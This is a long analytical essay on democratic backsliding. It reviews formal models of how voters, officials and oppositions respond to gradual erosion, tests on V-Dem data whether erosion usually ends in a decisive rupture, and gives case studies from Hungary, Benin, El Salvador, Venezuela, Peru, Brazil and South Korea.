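Fearon supports his claim that expectations matter with the sudden spread of democracy between 1989 and 1992, when the share of countries that were democracies rose from about a third to almost half. Eighteen of the 31 transitions happened outside Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. Because so many countries are unlikely to have reached some necessary level of wealth or equality at once, he thinks people were following examples abroad. But the end of the Cold War also changed which governments the great powers supported, and people may not coordinate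 to defend a democracy in the same way they coordinate to create one.

Well-known laws can help officials coordinate their resistance. Dragu and Polborn (2021) argue that human rights laws shape what administrators expect of one another when a superior orders them to violate those rights. If every official knows that torture is illegal, and knows that the others know it, each can expect colleagues to object. This suggests another advantage for a leader who changes the law first, since officials have less reason to expect colleagues to refuse a lawful order.

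Independent watchdogs could supply the missing signal, and Fearon thinks election monitors sometimes do, but people have to trust them. The University of Chicago's *When oversight is contested, citizens are less likely to hold incumbents accountable* describes a model by Robert Gulotty and Zhaotian Luo in which citizens hear of a controversy and must decide whether it is backsliding. A leader who persuades citizens that the watchdog is partisan makes even its accurate warnings less useful.

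Legislators can coordinate more easily because there are few of them, but they may have their own reasons to let small steps pass. Grillo, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Theories of Democratic Backsliding*, review a model by Howell, Shepsle and Wolton in which legislators tolerate a modest increase in the leader's power because they might want the leader to use it in an emergency. Blocking the next increase does not take back the power already granted, so each concession becomes the starting point for another.

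### Two models of how voters let it happen

Voters can remove a leader by secret ballot without the risks of protest or disobedience. Two formal models help explain why they might choose not to. Grillo and colleagues present simplified versions of both that treat the electorate as a single decision-maker and so leave out the coordination problem.

Luo and Przeworski (2019), in *Democracy and Its Vulnerabilities*, ask why people who will suffer from the erosion of democracy don't react in time. Their model has a leader, voters and a series of challengers. In each period the leader decides whether to tilt the rules, and the voters then decide whether to keep supporting the leader. Every tilt increases the leader's chance of staying in office without the voters' support, and the advantage never shrinks. The model assumes that voters see each step and value democracy only because it lets them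 replace a leader with a better one.

For example, policies might lie on a line, with the voters' preferred policy at 0 and the leader's at 0.3. The challenger's policy is sometimes 0 and sometimes −1. If the voters' loss is the square of the distance from their preferred policy, they lose 0.09 under the leader, nothing under the good challenger and 1 under the bad one. When the challenger is bad, voters gain 0.91 in the current period by keeping the leader, even if the leader has just tilted the rules. They are worse off later if a good challenger appears and they can no longer remove the leader. When good challengers are rare, voters may accept that risk every time.

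In Luo and Przeworski's model, backsliding can happen in two ways. Under "populism", voters like the leader so much that they knowingly accept the erosion of democracy. Under "polarization", voters oppose the leader whoever the challenger is, so the leader can stay in office only by backsliding. Democracy is safe when voters find the rival politicians neither very attractive nor very unattractive.

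Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg (2025), in *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, make nearly the opposite assumptions. Their voters oppose authoritarianism but do not know whether the government is an ideologue, which wants more power only to change policy, or a closet autocrat, which also wants power for its own sake. The government proposes a reform that would expand its powers. Voters see the reform and either keep the government or replace it with a challenger who leaves policy unchanged. If the government survives, it uses its new powers.

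Grillo and colleagues give payoffs from which it is possible to work out how much the voters will accept. Let *b* be the policy change they want, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *a* the probability that the government is a closet autocrat. A reform of size *r* allows a policy change of the same size, and either type of government will make full use of it. Voters lose (*r* − *b*)² because the policy differs from the one they want, plus *r*² if the government is a closet autocrat. Replacing the government costs them *b*². They therefore accept the reform if

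(*r* − *b*)² + *ar*² ≤ *b*², which simplifies to *r* ≤ 2*b*/(1 + *a*).

If *b* is 0.4 and voters see a 10% chance that the government is a closet autocrat, they accept a reform of up to 0.73. If they see a 60% chance, the limit falls to 0.5. In one equilibrium, both types of government propose the largest reform that voters will accept, so voters learn nothing about the government's aims from the proposal. With a reform of 0.73, voters lose 0.11 under an ideologue, 0.64 under a closet autocrat and 0.16 under the challenger. Keeping the government therefore has a 90% chance of leaving them slightly better off than replacing it, and a 10% chance of leaving them much worse off.

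Voters who trust their government can therefore permit more damage than suspicious ones. Grillo and colleagues note that this makes established democracies more vulnerable, other things being equal, because their citizens are less likely to suspect a threat. But wary voters also reject reforms that an ideologue would have used only for policies those voters wanted. Chiopris and colleagues found support for their model in a survey experiment in Poland.

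### Does the order of the steps matter?

If voters are unsure of an ambitious leader's aims, the leader should start with mild violations. But a model by Grillo and Prato suggests that a leader can benefit from starting with something alarming and then backing off, because voters are relieved.

*Dynamic Democratic Backsliding* (Yeung, 2025) tested whether the order of democratic violations affects how voters respond, using a sample of 4,234 American adults. They read about a fictional governor who shared their party and policy views and took six actions, three months apart. After each action, they said whether they would vote to recall the governor. The violations ranged from barring election officials from accepting non-profit funding to proposing to abolish the bipartisan election commission. A comparison group read about controversial decisions that did not violate democratic principles.

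| Order of violations | Voted for removal after one action | After two actions | At least once in six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildest first | 30% | 46% | About 81% |
| Most severe first | 52% | About 68% | About 81% |

Starting with mild violations delayed the backlash but didn't reduce the number of people who eventually turned against the governor. In the comparison group, 60% voted for removal at least once. Mixing severe and mild violations protected the governor about as well as building up gradually, so a leader may not need a careful plan, as long as the worst violation doesn't come first.

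A delay could matter much more in real politics, where a leader can use the extra time to weaken the courts or the election authority. The fictional governor's actions never affected the recall elections. The participants also answered alone and at no risk, so the experiment shows how people judge a leader's intentions, not whether they would join a protest. The violations were fairly similar in severity, with average harm ratings between 50 and 68 on a 101-point scale. A leader who began with something as extreme as a coup might face a much faster reaction.

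### The opposition's dilemma

Opposition parties and civic groups must decide how to respond before they know how far the leader will go. *Alarm or Caution?* (Somer and McCoy 2026) describes three positions. Cautioners see some violations but no imminent danger, and stick to normal politics. Alarmists see an imminent threat and favour extraordinary measures, such as general strikes. Strategic alarmists also see a threat but avoid the most disruptive methods because they doubt the public would support them.

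All three appeared in Turkey before the 2010 referendum, which bundled popular reforms with changes that let the government pack the courts. Many cautioners voted for it under the slogan "Insufficient but Yes". Some strategic alarmists also voted for it, hoping to keep the government on a democratic path. Alarmists warned that the damage could be irreversible, and some called for a boycott or a general strike.

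A shocking event can bring these groups together. In March 2025 the leader of the Senate Democrats helped pass a funding bill, angering members who wanted to resist Trump by letting the government shut down. By late January 2026, after federal immigration officers had killed two American citizens in Minneapolis, the Democrats united in threatening a partial shutdown. Somer and McCoy attribute this unity to a growing sense that democracy was under threat.

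In *When Does Backsliding Lead to Breakdown?*, Cleary and Öztürk compare five countries and divide opposition behaviour into moderate and radical. Moderate opponents try to block particular measures and wait for the next election, while radical opponents try to remove the leader before then. Moderation is easier in a leader's first term, when opponents can still hope to win the next election, but each successful encroachment weakens them. Cleary and Öztürk therefore expect radical attempts mainly after the leader has won a second election.

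| Country and leader | Opposition after the leader's second victory | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Venezuela, Hugo Chávez | Coup attempt, general strike and mass protests in 2002–03 | The leader consolidated power |
| Turkey, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan | Legal case to ban his party in 2008; coup attempt in 2016 | The leader consolidated power |
| Thailand, Thaksin Shinawatra | Election boycott and appeals to the king and army in 2006 | The army removed the leader |
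| Ecuador, Rafael Correa | Elections, lawsuits and protests against particular policies | Democracy survived |
| Bolivia, Evo Morales | Mostly moderate until a disputed election in 2019 | The leader resigned at the army's suggestion |

Turkey shows how an attempt to remove a leader can backfire. In 2008 the chief prosecutor asked the top court to ban Erdoğan's party for undermining secularism. The court narrowly declined to ban the party and cut its public funding instead. Two years later, amid rumours of another case, the party put its court reforms to a referendum. Many liberals and European Union officials supported the reforms because they thought the judges had overstepped. The coup attempt of July 2016 gave Erdoğan an even larger opportunity. His approval rating rose to 68%, the government dismissed about 100,000 people from public jobs, and within a year voters narrowly approved a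 powerful presidency.

In Ecuador, opposition leaders tried to avoid giving Correa a similar excuse. When a crowd at one protest chanted for him to go, Jaime Nebot, the mayor of Guayaquil, replied that they would have to remove him at the ballot box.

Cleary and Öztürk adapted their framework from the political scientist Laura Gamboa, who compared Colombia and Venezuela. She found that the opposition's response was critical to democracy's survival in Colombia and its collapse in Venezuela. In her account, the danger comes from pursuing a radical goal, removing the president early, through methods outside the institutions, such as coups or boycotts. Neither the goal nor the methods are necessarily harmful alone. Cleary and Öztürk disagree, because the Turkish prosecutor worked through the courts and still did serious damage.

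The evidence is suggestive, but five cases cannot show that radical tactics caused the breakdowns. Opponents in Turkey and Venezuela may have turned to radical tactics because their leaders were already more dangerous. Cleary and Öztürk concede that Erdoğan might have gone after the judges anyway. The outcomes also depend on how breakdown is defined, since other scholars consider Ecuador under Correa close to competitive authoritarianism. An opposition is also rarely united enough to choose a single strategy. Turkey's opposition parties resisted the 2016 coup attempt, but their politicians were among those the government jailed afterwards.

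Moderation can fail too. In 2016, Bolivia's opposition won a referendum that upheld presidential term limits, but the constitutional court then let Morales run again. Somer and McCoy think the Turkish opposition's focus on winning elections may have slowed backsliding but did not stop it. By the time the danger is clear enough to unite the opposition, the leader may already control the institutions that moderate opponents rely on.

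### When a seizure becomes worth the risk

The leader must also choose between continuing step by step and seizing full power in one illegal act. Fearon, building on an argument by Adam Przeworski, considers two parties that can either compete in elections or fight for permanent control. If fighting would destroy a fifth of what they are competing for, each party prefers elections as long as its chance of winning them is at least 80% of its chance of winning by force. A party with a 50% chance by force needs a 40% chance at the polls, while one with a 90% chance by force needs 72%. A leader who gains control of the army therefore needs a better chance of winning elections to keep preferring them.

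The same reasoning can apply to a leader who removes checks one at a time. The following rule and its numbers are invented for illustration. Full power is worth 10 to the leader, a failed seizure is worth −10, and a seizure succeeds with probability *p*. The expected value of striking is 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*), or 20*p* − 10. The leader strikes if this exceeds *c*, the value of carrying on without a seizure.

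| Checks removed | Chance of success (*p*) | Value of striking (20*p* − 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | −4 |
| 1 | 0.40 | −2 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 7 |

A leader who expects a fairly comfortable future, worth 4, strikes after removing the fourth check. One who expects to lose office and face prosecution, a future worth −5, strikes at once despite a 70% chance of failure. For a leader who already gets nearly everything they want through erosion, carrying on might be worth 9. That leader would never strike, because a seizure is worth only 7 even with all five checks gone.

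Erosion therefore usually makes a seizure both easier and less necessary. Suppose carrying on is worth 3 to the leader at first and gains one point with each check removed. After five checks it is worth 8, more than the 7 from striking, so the leader holds back. If an unexpected election defeat then cuts the value of carrying on to −5, the leader strikes. The chance of success is now 85%, up from 30% at the start.

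The rule leaves out the option of waiting. A leader who has removed four checks and is sure of removing the fifth should delay, because the seizure will soon be worth 7 instead of 5. The rule also assumes that the leader knows the odds, but advisers may be afraid to report that the army is unreliable. It also leaves out opponents who might act first. In a 2021 model by Miller, which Grillo and colleagues review, an opposition with little hope of winning elections raises false alarms to bring the leader down, and the leader responds with more power grabs. Even a leader who is very likely to win the next election may then strike.

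The chance of success also depends on whether opponents can coordinate. When a leader removes checks quietly, officials and citizens may not know whether anyone else will resist, but an open seizure is blatant enough that it can bring them together. A leader who mistakes their earlier silence for consent could badly overestimate *p*.

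## Does gradual erosion usually end in one decisive rupture?

Erosion can make an open seizure of power both easier and less necessary, so theory alone cannot show how often erosion leads to one. Finding out requires counting real cases, and the count depends heavily on what qualifies as a rupture.

### Two tests of a rupture

Under a narrow test, a rupture occurs when a leader illegally suspends the constitution, the legislature or the courts, as Fujimori did in Peru in 1992. Such acts are easy to date and usually break a written rule. But the test misses cases such as an electoral commission disqualifying every opposition party under a law passed the year before.

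Under a broad test, a rupture is any single, dated act, lawful or not, after which the government can no longer lose power through an election. This test is closer to what matters for democracy, but applying it requires judging how an election would have gone without the act.

An illegal power grab can fail to end democracy. Yoon's martial law in South Korea was an illegal attempt to shut down the legislature, but it collapsed within hours and the opposition won the next presidential election.

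The broad test should also count an act as a rupture only if the opposition still had a realistic chance of winning just before it. Otherwise, almost every breakdown will count as having one. Suppose an opposition party starts with a 50% chance of winning the next election, and five laws each take away ten points. The fifth law leaves the party with no chance, but it does no more damage than any of the other four. If a court instead bans the party while its chance is still 40%, the ban alone removes 40 of the original 50 points.

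### What existing data show about tempo

The best evidence on speed comes from V-Dem's autocratization episodes. In *Disruption or Erosion?*, Walz sorted 94 episodes that began in democracies since 1900 by how long they lasted. He tried cut-offs from one to ten years and found that five years, slightly longer than a usual term between elections, produced the most uniform groups. With that cut-off, 69 episodes were fast and 25 were slow.

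About 85% of breakdowns were fast. Walz attributes 64 regime changes to fast episodes and 11 to slow ones, though the share is approximate because his counts by type add up to two more episodes than he lists as finished. More than half of the fast breakdowns have happened since 1989. Walz concludes that slow erosion has joined sudden collapse as a way for democracies to fail, but has not replaced it.

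Lührmann and Lindberg's finding that 63% of episodes since 1991 were gradual does not necessarily contradict Walz's, because they classified episodes by how leaders gained and enlarged their power, while he used only duration. If a leader who took office lawfully destroys a democracy in four years, the breakdown is gradual by their method and fast by his. Walz's figures also include military coups, and they understate slow breakdowns because at least ten of the 25 slow episodes were still under way when he wrote.

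Walz suggests that elections explain the difference in speed. A leader who wants to avoid being voted out can change the rules abruptly, before the next free election, or slowly enough that opponents struggle to identify the threat and mobilise against it. But a fast episode may contain no rupture, and a slow one may contain several. The dates of episodes are also uncertain. In a commentary published with the report by Nord and colleagues, four of V-Dem's principal investigators call the start and end points "in many respects arbitrary".

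Baturo and Tolstrup's dataset of power grabs records 495 takeovers by 279 leaders in 132 countries between 1918 and 2019. At least 216 of the takeovers, or 44%, were therefore not the leader's first. This suggests that many leaders expand their power in several separate steps, although the data include dictators as well as elected leaders.

Goldsmith describes his 147 self-coups as overlapping with these more gradual takeovers. Even if all of them were among Baturo and Tolstrup's 495 events, they would make up only 30% of the total. Adding all 90 of his borderline cases would raise the share to 48%. This is a rough ceiling because the two datasets cover different years and define their events differently. Still, it suggests that most expansions of a sitting leader's power involve no self-coup.

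*Regime Transitions Revisited* (Djuve 2021) uses a dataset of more than 2,000 regimes since 1789 that sorts their endings into 14 types. Djuve defines a regime as the formal and informal rules for choosing leaders, so a new constitution can end one regime and begin another without soldiers in the streets. By this definition, Georgia had four transitions between 1991 and 2017. One was the adoption of a strongly presidential constitution in 1995, which some accounts call a self-coup even though parliament passed it.

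Djuve also found that incumbent takeovers are most common where checks on the executive are moderately strong. She argues that moderate checks give a leader both a reason and an opportunity to remove them. If the same pattern holds within a country over time, erosion should first raise the risk of a takeover, then lower it once few checks are left to remove.

Historical case studies can give the impression that erosion and rupture nearly always go together. Moss, Fung and Westad (2024) introduce eleven case studies of breakdown in *When Democracy Breaks* and conclude that long erosion almost always came first, even when the collapse looked sudden. In Germany, President Paul von Hindenburg governed through emergency powers from 1930, about three years before Hitler used the Reichstag fire to seize such powers. Southern US states suppressed criticism of slavery for some thirty years before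 they seceded in 1860–61.

But even if most ruptures follow erosion, most erosion may not lead to a rupture. If 15 of 60 eroding democracies suffered a rupture, and one healthy democracy did too, erosion would have come before 15 of the 16 ruptures (94%), but only 25% of the eroding democracies would have had one. Moss and colleagues chose countries where democracy had already broken, so their cases cannot show what share of eroding democracies rupture. Some democracies also survive aggrandizement, and *Democracy in Trouble* (Williamson, Akor and Edgell 2024) compares five of them with similar cases.

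### A count of recent breakdowns

By the end of 2025, democracy had broken down in 15 countries whose autocratization episodes were still under way. Nord and colleagues discuss eleven of them by name. Based on country scores, the other four appear to be Ivory Coast, Mali, the Philippines and Ukraine.

Five of the 15 cases provide little evidence about erosion by elected leaders. Soldiers took power in Burkina Faso, Niger and Mali, although it was already doubtful whether Mali's government was democratic. In the other two, war makes it hard to blame the elected government. Libya fell into civil war in 2014, and Ukraine has been unable to hold national elections under martial law since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022.

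The table classifies the other ten. These are original judgements, not V-Dem's, and "arguable" marks cases where informed people could reasonably disagree.

| Country | Narrow test | Broad test | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | No | No | Change came through laws and amendments; the government lost in 2026 |
| Serbia | No | No | Pressure on media and elections built up over years, with no single decisive act |
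| India | No | No | The governing party lost its own majority in the 2024 election |
| Mexico | No | No | A 2024 constitutional amendment introduced elections for judges, but opponents can still compete |
| Indonesia | No | No | The president left office in 2024 at the end of his second term |
| Philippines | No | No | The president left office in 2022 at the end of his only permitted term |
| Georgia | No | Arguable | Disputed election of October 2024 |
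| Ivory Coast | No | Arguable | Ruling of September 2020 that allowed the president a third term and rejected 40 of 44 candidates |
| Nicaragua | No | Arguable | Arrests of leading challengers in 2021 |
| El Salvador | Arguable | Arguable | Removal of the constitutional judges in May 2021 |

None of the ten breakdowns clearly passes either test. If every arguable case counts, one passes the narrow test and four pass the broad one, so most still happened without a decisive rupture.

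All ten countries were electoral autocracies at the end of 2025, so they still held multiparty elections. Burkina Faso, Niger, Mali and Libya, where soldiers or civil war ended democracy, are all closed autocracies. The pattern is similar among the 14 countries that were electoral autocracies when their current episodes began, six of which have since become closed autocracies. Soldiers seized power in Guinea, Guinea-Bissau and Myanmar, the Taliban conquered Afghanistan, and Haiti's state largely collapsed. Belarus is the only one of the six where a sitting leader brought about the change. Elected leaders can evidently end democracy without abolishing elections, so they have less need for an open break.

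Data on election quality also suggest that erosion does not regularly end with the government making itself impossible to defeat. V-Dem's principal investigators note that aggrandizement has mainly damaged freedom of expression and association. Among countries that still hold elections, they find no significant average decline in electoral integrity over the past decade, although averages can hide severe damage in individual countries.

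The ten cases may still understate the number of ruptures. Some of these governments could yet seize power openly, and countries where leaders did this long ago may have dropped off the list because their scores stopped falling. The next table therefore covers seven well-known cases that are not among V-Dem's ongoing episodes.

| Country | Narrow test | Broad test | Main act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peru | Yes | Arguable | The president closed Congress in 1992, but opponents competed in 1995 |
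| Belarus | Yes | Yes | The president replaced the elected parliament after a disputed referendum in 1996 |
| Venezuela | Yes | Arguable | A rival assembly took over the legislature's powers in 2017 |
| Turkey | No | Arguable | Arrest of the president's main challenger in 2025 |
| Bangladesh | No | Arguable | Abolition in 2011 of the neutral governments that had supervised elections |
| Benin | No | Yes | Exclusion of every opposition party in 2019 |
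| Tunisia | Yes | Yes | The president suspended parliament in 2021 |

Here four of the seven cases pass the narrow test, and between three and seven pass the broad one. These cases are famous partly because of their dramatic moments, so ruptures are probably overrepresented among them. The two tables together cover 17 cases, with four or five ruptures under the narrow test and three to 11 under the broad one. Ruptures are a majority only under the broad test, and only if most of the arguable cases count.

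Timing seems to further weaken the idea that erosion *ends* in a rupture. Eleven of the 17 countries had an act that passes or arguably passes at least one test. In six of them (Peru, Tunisia, El Salvador, Belarus, Bangladesh and Benin), it came within three years of the leader taking office. In the other five, it came after the leader or governing party had held power for at least nine years (nine in Ivory Coast, 12 in Georgia, 14 in Nicaragua, 18 in Venezuela and 22 in Turkey).

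That gap fits Walz's argument that leaders either act before the next election or proceed slowly, but 11 hand-picked cases are too few to confirm it. Only the five later acts followed long erosion, and of those, only Venezuela's clearly suspended the constitution, the legislature or the courts illegally.

The cases fall into four patterns, depending on whether a rupture occurred and what came before and after it.

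| Pattern | Sequence | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| No rupture | Many lawful or semi-lawful steps, none decisive alone | Hungary, India, Serbia |
| Rupture last | Legal preparation, then one act that ends competition | Benin |
| Rupture first | An early seizure, then laws that make its results permanent | El Salvador, Tunisia |
| Several small ruptures | Repeated breaks with the rules, each after a new threat to the government | Venezuela, Nicaragua |

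### Hungary: erosion without a rupture

Hungary was a liberal democracy when Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010. That majority allowed Fidesz to replace the constitution the following year without opposition support. The government lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, which removed many senior judges at once, and redrew the electoral districts. In 2018, owners friendly to the government gave hundreds of media outlets to a single foundation.

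Hungary came closest to a rupture in March 2020, when parliament allowed the government to rule by decree during the pandemic and set no end date. But parliament kept sitting, and it ended rule by decree under that law in June. The law expanded Orbán's powers without suspending any institution or deciding the next election.

Nord and colleagues date Hungary's move into electoral autocracy to 2018, but no single event that year marked the end of democracy. The accumulated damage had become large enough to cross V-Dem's threshold. Hungary's score on the Liberal Democracy Index fell by 0.45 over the whole episode, the largest drop among the 44 countries that were autocratizing in 2025. Burkina Faso, which had two successful coups in 2022, lost 0.41. By this measure, a country can lose as much through many small steps as through an armed seizure of power. Yet Hungarian voters still removed Orbán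 in April 2026, so no earlier act had made his government impossible to defeat.

### Benin: legal preparation, then exclusion

Benin was one of West Africa's most competitive democracies when Patrice Talon, a wealthy cotton trader, won the presidency in 2016. Two years later his government set up a special court for economic crimes and terrorism. In October 2018 the court sentenced Sébastien Ajavon, who had come third in the presidential election, to 20 years in prison for drug trafficking. He had already left the country. Talon's former personal lawyer, Joseph Djogbénou, became head of the Constitutional Court the same year.

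The legislature then passed new laws on parties and elections. A party now needed 10% of the national vote to win any seats and a deposit of more than $400,000 to run a full list of candidates. In February 2019 the Constitutional Court ruled that each party also needed a certificate from the interior ministry showing that it complied with the new party law.

On 5 March 2019 the electoral commission announced that only two parties, both of which supported Talon, had qualified for the legislative election. The vote went ahead on 28 April with the internet cut off, and turnout fell from roughly 66% four years earlier to about 27%. The two parties shared all 83 seats. When protests broke out in Cotonou, the largest city, security forces opened fire and killed several people.

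No one suspended the constitution, the legislature or the courts, so the exclusion fails the narrow test. The commission, the ministry and the judges could each say they were applying the law. But in a single day, about eight weeks before the vote, the opposition lost its chance of winning seats. That makes Benin the clearest case of a rupture that passes only the broad test.

The new legislature unanimously amended the constitution in November 2019 to protect President Talon. Presidential candidates now needed the sponsorship of at least 10% of legislators and mayors, almost all of whom were soon his allies. Talon won re-election in 2021 with 86% of the vote, while his best-known opponents were in exile, in jail or off the ballot.

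The exclusion was temporary. An opposition party, Les Démocrates, won 28 of the 109 seats in the enlarged legislature in 2023, and Nord and colleagues now list Benin as democratizing, although still an electoral autocracy. A rupture under the broad test can therefore suspend real competition for several years rather than end it permanently.

### El Salvador: a seizure that made later steps lawful

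On 9 February 2020, eight months after taking office, President Nayib Bukele entered El Salvador's legislature with armed soldiers and police to press legislators to approve a $109 million security loan. He sat in the speaker's chair, prayed and left, giving them a week to act. They did not give in, and the legislature kept working. By most accounts this was an illegal threat of force, but it met neither test of a rupture because it suspended nothing and left his opponents in control of the legislature.

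Voters soon gave Bukele the control of the legislature that he had failed to get with soldiers. His party, New Ideas, won 56 of the 84 seats in February 2021. On 1 May, its first day, the new legislature dismissed the attorney general and all five judges of the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber. The judges ruled their removal unconstitutional, but police escorted their replacements into the court building that night.

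It is debatable whether this was an illegal suspension of a court. The constitution lets a two-thirds majority remove Supreme Court judges, but only for reasons set out in law, and the legislature gave the judges no proper chance to defend themselves. The court also kept operating, with new members. The episode could be classed as an abuse of a lawful power, based on the vote, or as a self-coup against the judiciary, based on the ignored ruling and the police escort.

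What followed was mostly lawful, at least in form:

- In August 2021 the legislature forced judges over 60, or with 30 years of service, to retire. This affected about a third of the country's judges.
- In September the new constitutional judges ruled that a president could stand for immediate re-election, which earlier judges had understood the constitution to forbid.
- In March 2022, after gangs killed 87 people in three days, the legislature declared a state of emergency. It has renewed the measure every month since, and the police have arrested more than 80,000 people.
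- In June 2023, eight months before the next election, the legislature cut its own size from 84 seats to 60, which favoured the largest party.

Bukele won a second term in February 2024 with about 85% of the vote, and his party took 54 of the 60 seats. In July 2025 the legislature abolished term limits.

The dismissals of May 2021 made this sequence possible, because independent judges could have blocked the ruling on re-election and later changes. Nord and colleagues compare the speed of El Salvador's decline between 2019 and 2021 to that of a military coup. But Bukele was already very popular and became more so as the murder rate fell, so his opponents had little chance of winning in 2024 even under fair rules. The dismissals mattered less for that result than for what will happen if his popularity fades, because the judges who would have forced him to leave after one term are gone.

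### Venezuela: a rupture for each new threat

Many political scientists considered Venezuela's elections unfair under Hugo Chávez, but the government could still lose one. In December 2015, two years into Nicolás Maduro's presidency and amid a severe economic crisis, the opposition won 112 of the 167 seats in the National Assembly. That two-thirds majority would have let the opposition remove senior officials and begin changing the constitution.

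The government responded through the courts. The old legislature appointed 13 new Supreme Court judges before it left. The court then suspended the election of the members from Amazonas state, which deprived the opposition of its two-thirds majority. When the new legislature swore in three of them anyway, the court declared it in contempt and annulled its decisions. In January 2016 the legislature was still open but had lost most of its power.

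The opposition next tried to remove Maduro through a recall referendum. If he lost before 10 January 2017, the country would hold a new presidential election. If he lost after that date, his vice-president would complete the term. In October 2016 lower courts ruled that signatures had been collected fraudulently, and the electoral council halted the process. The courts and the council did not have to close an institution or cancel a scheduled vote to stop the recall.

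In March 2017 Venezuela's Supreme Court went further and took over the legislature's powers. This openly breached the constitution, and it set off a kind of public resistance that the previous fifteen months of court orders had not. Even the attorney general, Luisa Ortega, a longtime government supporter, publicly condemned the ruling as a break in the constitutional order. The court withdrew the main parts of the ruling within three days.

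Mass protests continued for months, and more than 100 people died. Maduro called an election for an assembly to rewrite the constitution but skipped the referendum that Chávez had held first. The opposition boycotted the July vote. Smartmatic, the company that supplied the voting machines, said the official turnout was off by at least a million votes. In August the new assembly dismissed Ortega and claimed the power to make laws, which achieved much of what the court had attempted in March.

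This sequence passes the narrow test, but no single act clearly passes the broad one. The contempt ruling weakened the legislature, the halted referendum protected the presidency, and the new assembly displaced the last national institution the opposition controlled. In 2018 Maduro won re-election after the authorities had barred leading opponents and several major parties, and most of the opposition boycotted the vote.

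The government faced another serious challenge in 2024. María Corina Machado had won the opposition's primary with more than 90% of the vote, but the Supreme Court upheld a ban on her holding office. Edmundo González, a little-known former diplomat, ran in her place. After the election on 28 July, the electoral council declared Maduro the winner with about 52% but never published the results from individual polling stations. The opposition released tally sheets from more than 80% of the voting machines, which showed González with about 67%. The Supreme Court confirmed Maduro's victory, and he began a new term in January 2025.

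Maduro could still lose an election after the takeover of 2017, which is why officials needed to conceal the results seven years later. But the takeover had given him enough control over the courts, the electoral council and the armed forces to stay in office after losing.

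## Seizures attempted when a leader is blocked or about to lose office

Since 2020, several elected presidents have tried to keep or extend their power in a single move. They had less control over their countries' institutions than Maduro did. Kais Saied succeeded in Tunisia in 2021, but Donald Trump in the United States, Pedro Castillo in Peru, Jair Bolsonaro in Brazil and Yoon Suk Yeol in South Korea all failed. Alberto Fujimori's successful attempt in 1992 is the easiest to compare with Castillo's, because both men tried to close Peru's Congress.

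### Peru in 1992 and 2022

Fujimori's party held only a handful of seats in Congress. When he demanded that Congress approve decrees giving him extraordinary powers to fight terrorism, it resisted (Pion-Berlin, Bruneau and Goetze, *The Trump Self-Coup Attempt*, 2022). On 5 April 1992 he announced that he was dissolving Congress and reorganising the courts. Troops with tanks surrounded the Congress building and kept legislators out.

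Fujimori still had three years left in his term and had not exhausted the lawful options. Pion-Berlin and colleagues think he could have built a coalition in Congress but did not want to. Legislators later met elsewhere, declared the presidency vacant and swore in his vice-president, but no soldiers or ministries obeyed the new president. Fujimori's approval rating was around 80% in polls. A new constitution in 1993 allowed him to run again, and he won re-election in 1995.

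On 7 December 2022, Peru's Congress was about to vote on the third attempt to remove Pedro Castillo in his sixteen months as president, and prosecutors were investigating him for corruption. He had weakened almost none of the checks on his power, and a congressional committee had shelved his plan for a referendum on a new constitution. Shortly before noon, he announced on television that he was dissolving Congress, imposing a curfew and ruling by decree.

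Ministers resigned, and the armed forces and police issued a joint statement refusing to support him. Within about two hours, Congress voted to remove him, and his police escort arrested him on the way to the Mexican embassy.

Peru's Congress was unpopular in both 1992 and 2022, and both times legislators declared the president removed. In 1992 the army enforced President Alberto Fujimori's order to dissolve Congress, but in 2022 the police enforced Congress's decision to remove Pedro Castillo. Public opinion may have influenced the police, because Castillo's approval rating was only about 30%.

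The crisis continued after Castillo's attempt failed. According to RealClearWorld's *Peru and the Thorny Challenge of Political Transitions* (2023), his successor, Dina Boluarte, at first planned to stay in office until 2026, which set off mass protests. Security forces killed almost 50 people.

A court sentenced Castillo in November 2025 to more than 11 years in prison for conspiring to commit rebellion. The sentence was still not final in June 2026, and his preventive detention runs to March 2027 (Correo, *Se extingue plazo en este Gobierno para indultar a Castillo o Toledo*, 2026). In July a United Nations working group found his detention arbitrary and recommended his release (Muñoz, La República, 2026). The new government of Keiko Fujimori, Alberto's daughter, ruled out a pardon in August (Martinez, *Peru's Government Rules Out Pardons for Toledo and Castillo*, 2026).

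### Brazil: a decree that two commanders refused to back

Bolsonaro lost the presidential election of 30 October 2022 by less than two percentage points. Leaving office would end his special protection from prosecution as president, and he already faced several investigations. He had given thousands of military officers civilian government jobs and spent much of his term attacking the voting machines, but Congress, state governors and the electoral authorities remained largely independent.

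The army and air force commanders later testified that Bolsonaro had talked to the heads of the armed forces in December about a draft decree to overturn the election result. Both commanders refused to support it, while prosecutors said the navy commander had offered his troops. *Why Militaries Support Presidential Coups* (Grewal 2024) mentions reports that American pressure was decisive in convincing the generals to refuse. Bolsonaro never issued the decree, and he flew to Florida two days before his term ended.

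On 8 January 2023, a week after Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva took office, thousands of Bolsonaro's supporters stormed Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace. Many wanted the army to intervene, but it did not, and police regained control within hours. Bolsonaro was no longer president, so the riot was closer to an attempted coup against Lula than to a self-coup.

The Supreme Court convicted Bolsonaro in September 2025 and sentenced him to 27 years and three months. By November 2026 he was under house arrest, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Condenado a 27 anos, Bolsonaro pode deixar prisão domiciliar em 3 anos* (2026). A new law could shorten his sentence by changing how the punishment for two of his crimes is calculated (Martins (2026), *Lei da Dosimetria*), and could let him move to less restrictive custody sooner. By 4 December, two Supreme Court justices had backed the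 law, and voting was open until 15 December (Petrov (2026), *Two Brazil Justices Back Coup Sentence Cuts*).

### South Korea: soldiers deployed, but too late

Yoon was blocked but not about to lose office. His party had never controlled the National Assembly during his presidency, and the opposition won a landslide in April 2024. It then challenged his military appointments, began impeaching senior officials and threatened to cut his budget. His wife also faced allegations of stock manipulation. The former defence minister testified that Yoon linked the timing of martial law to the opposition's moves against her, according to the Hamburg research institute GIGA (2025).

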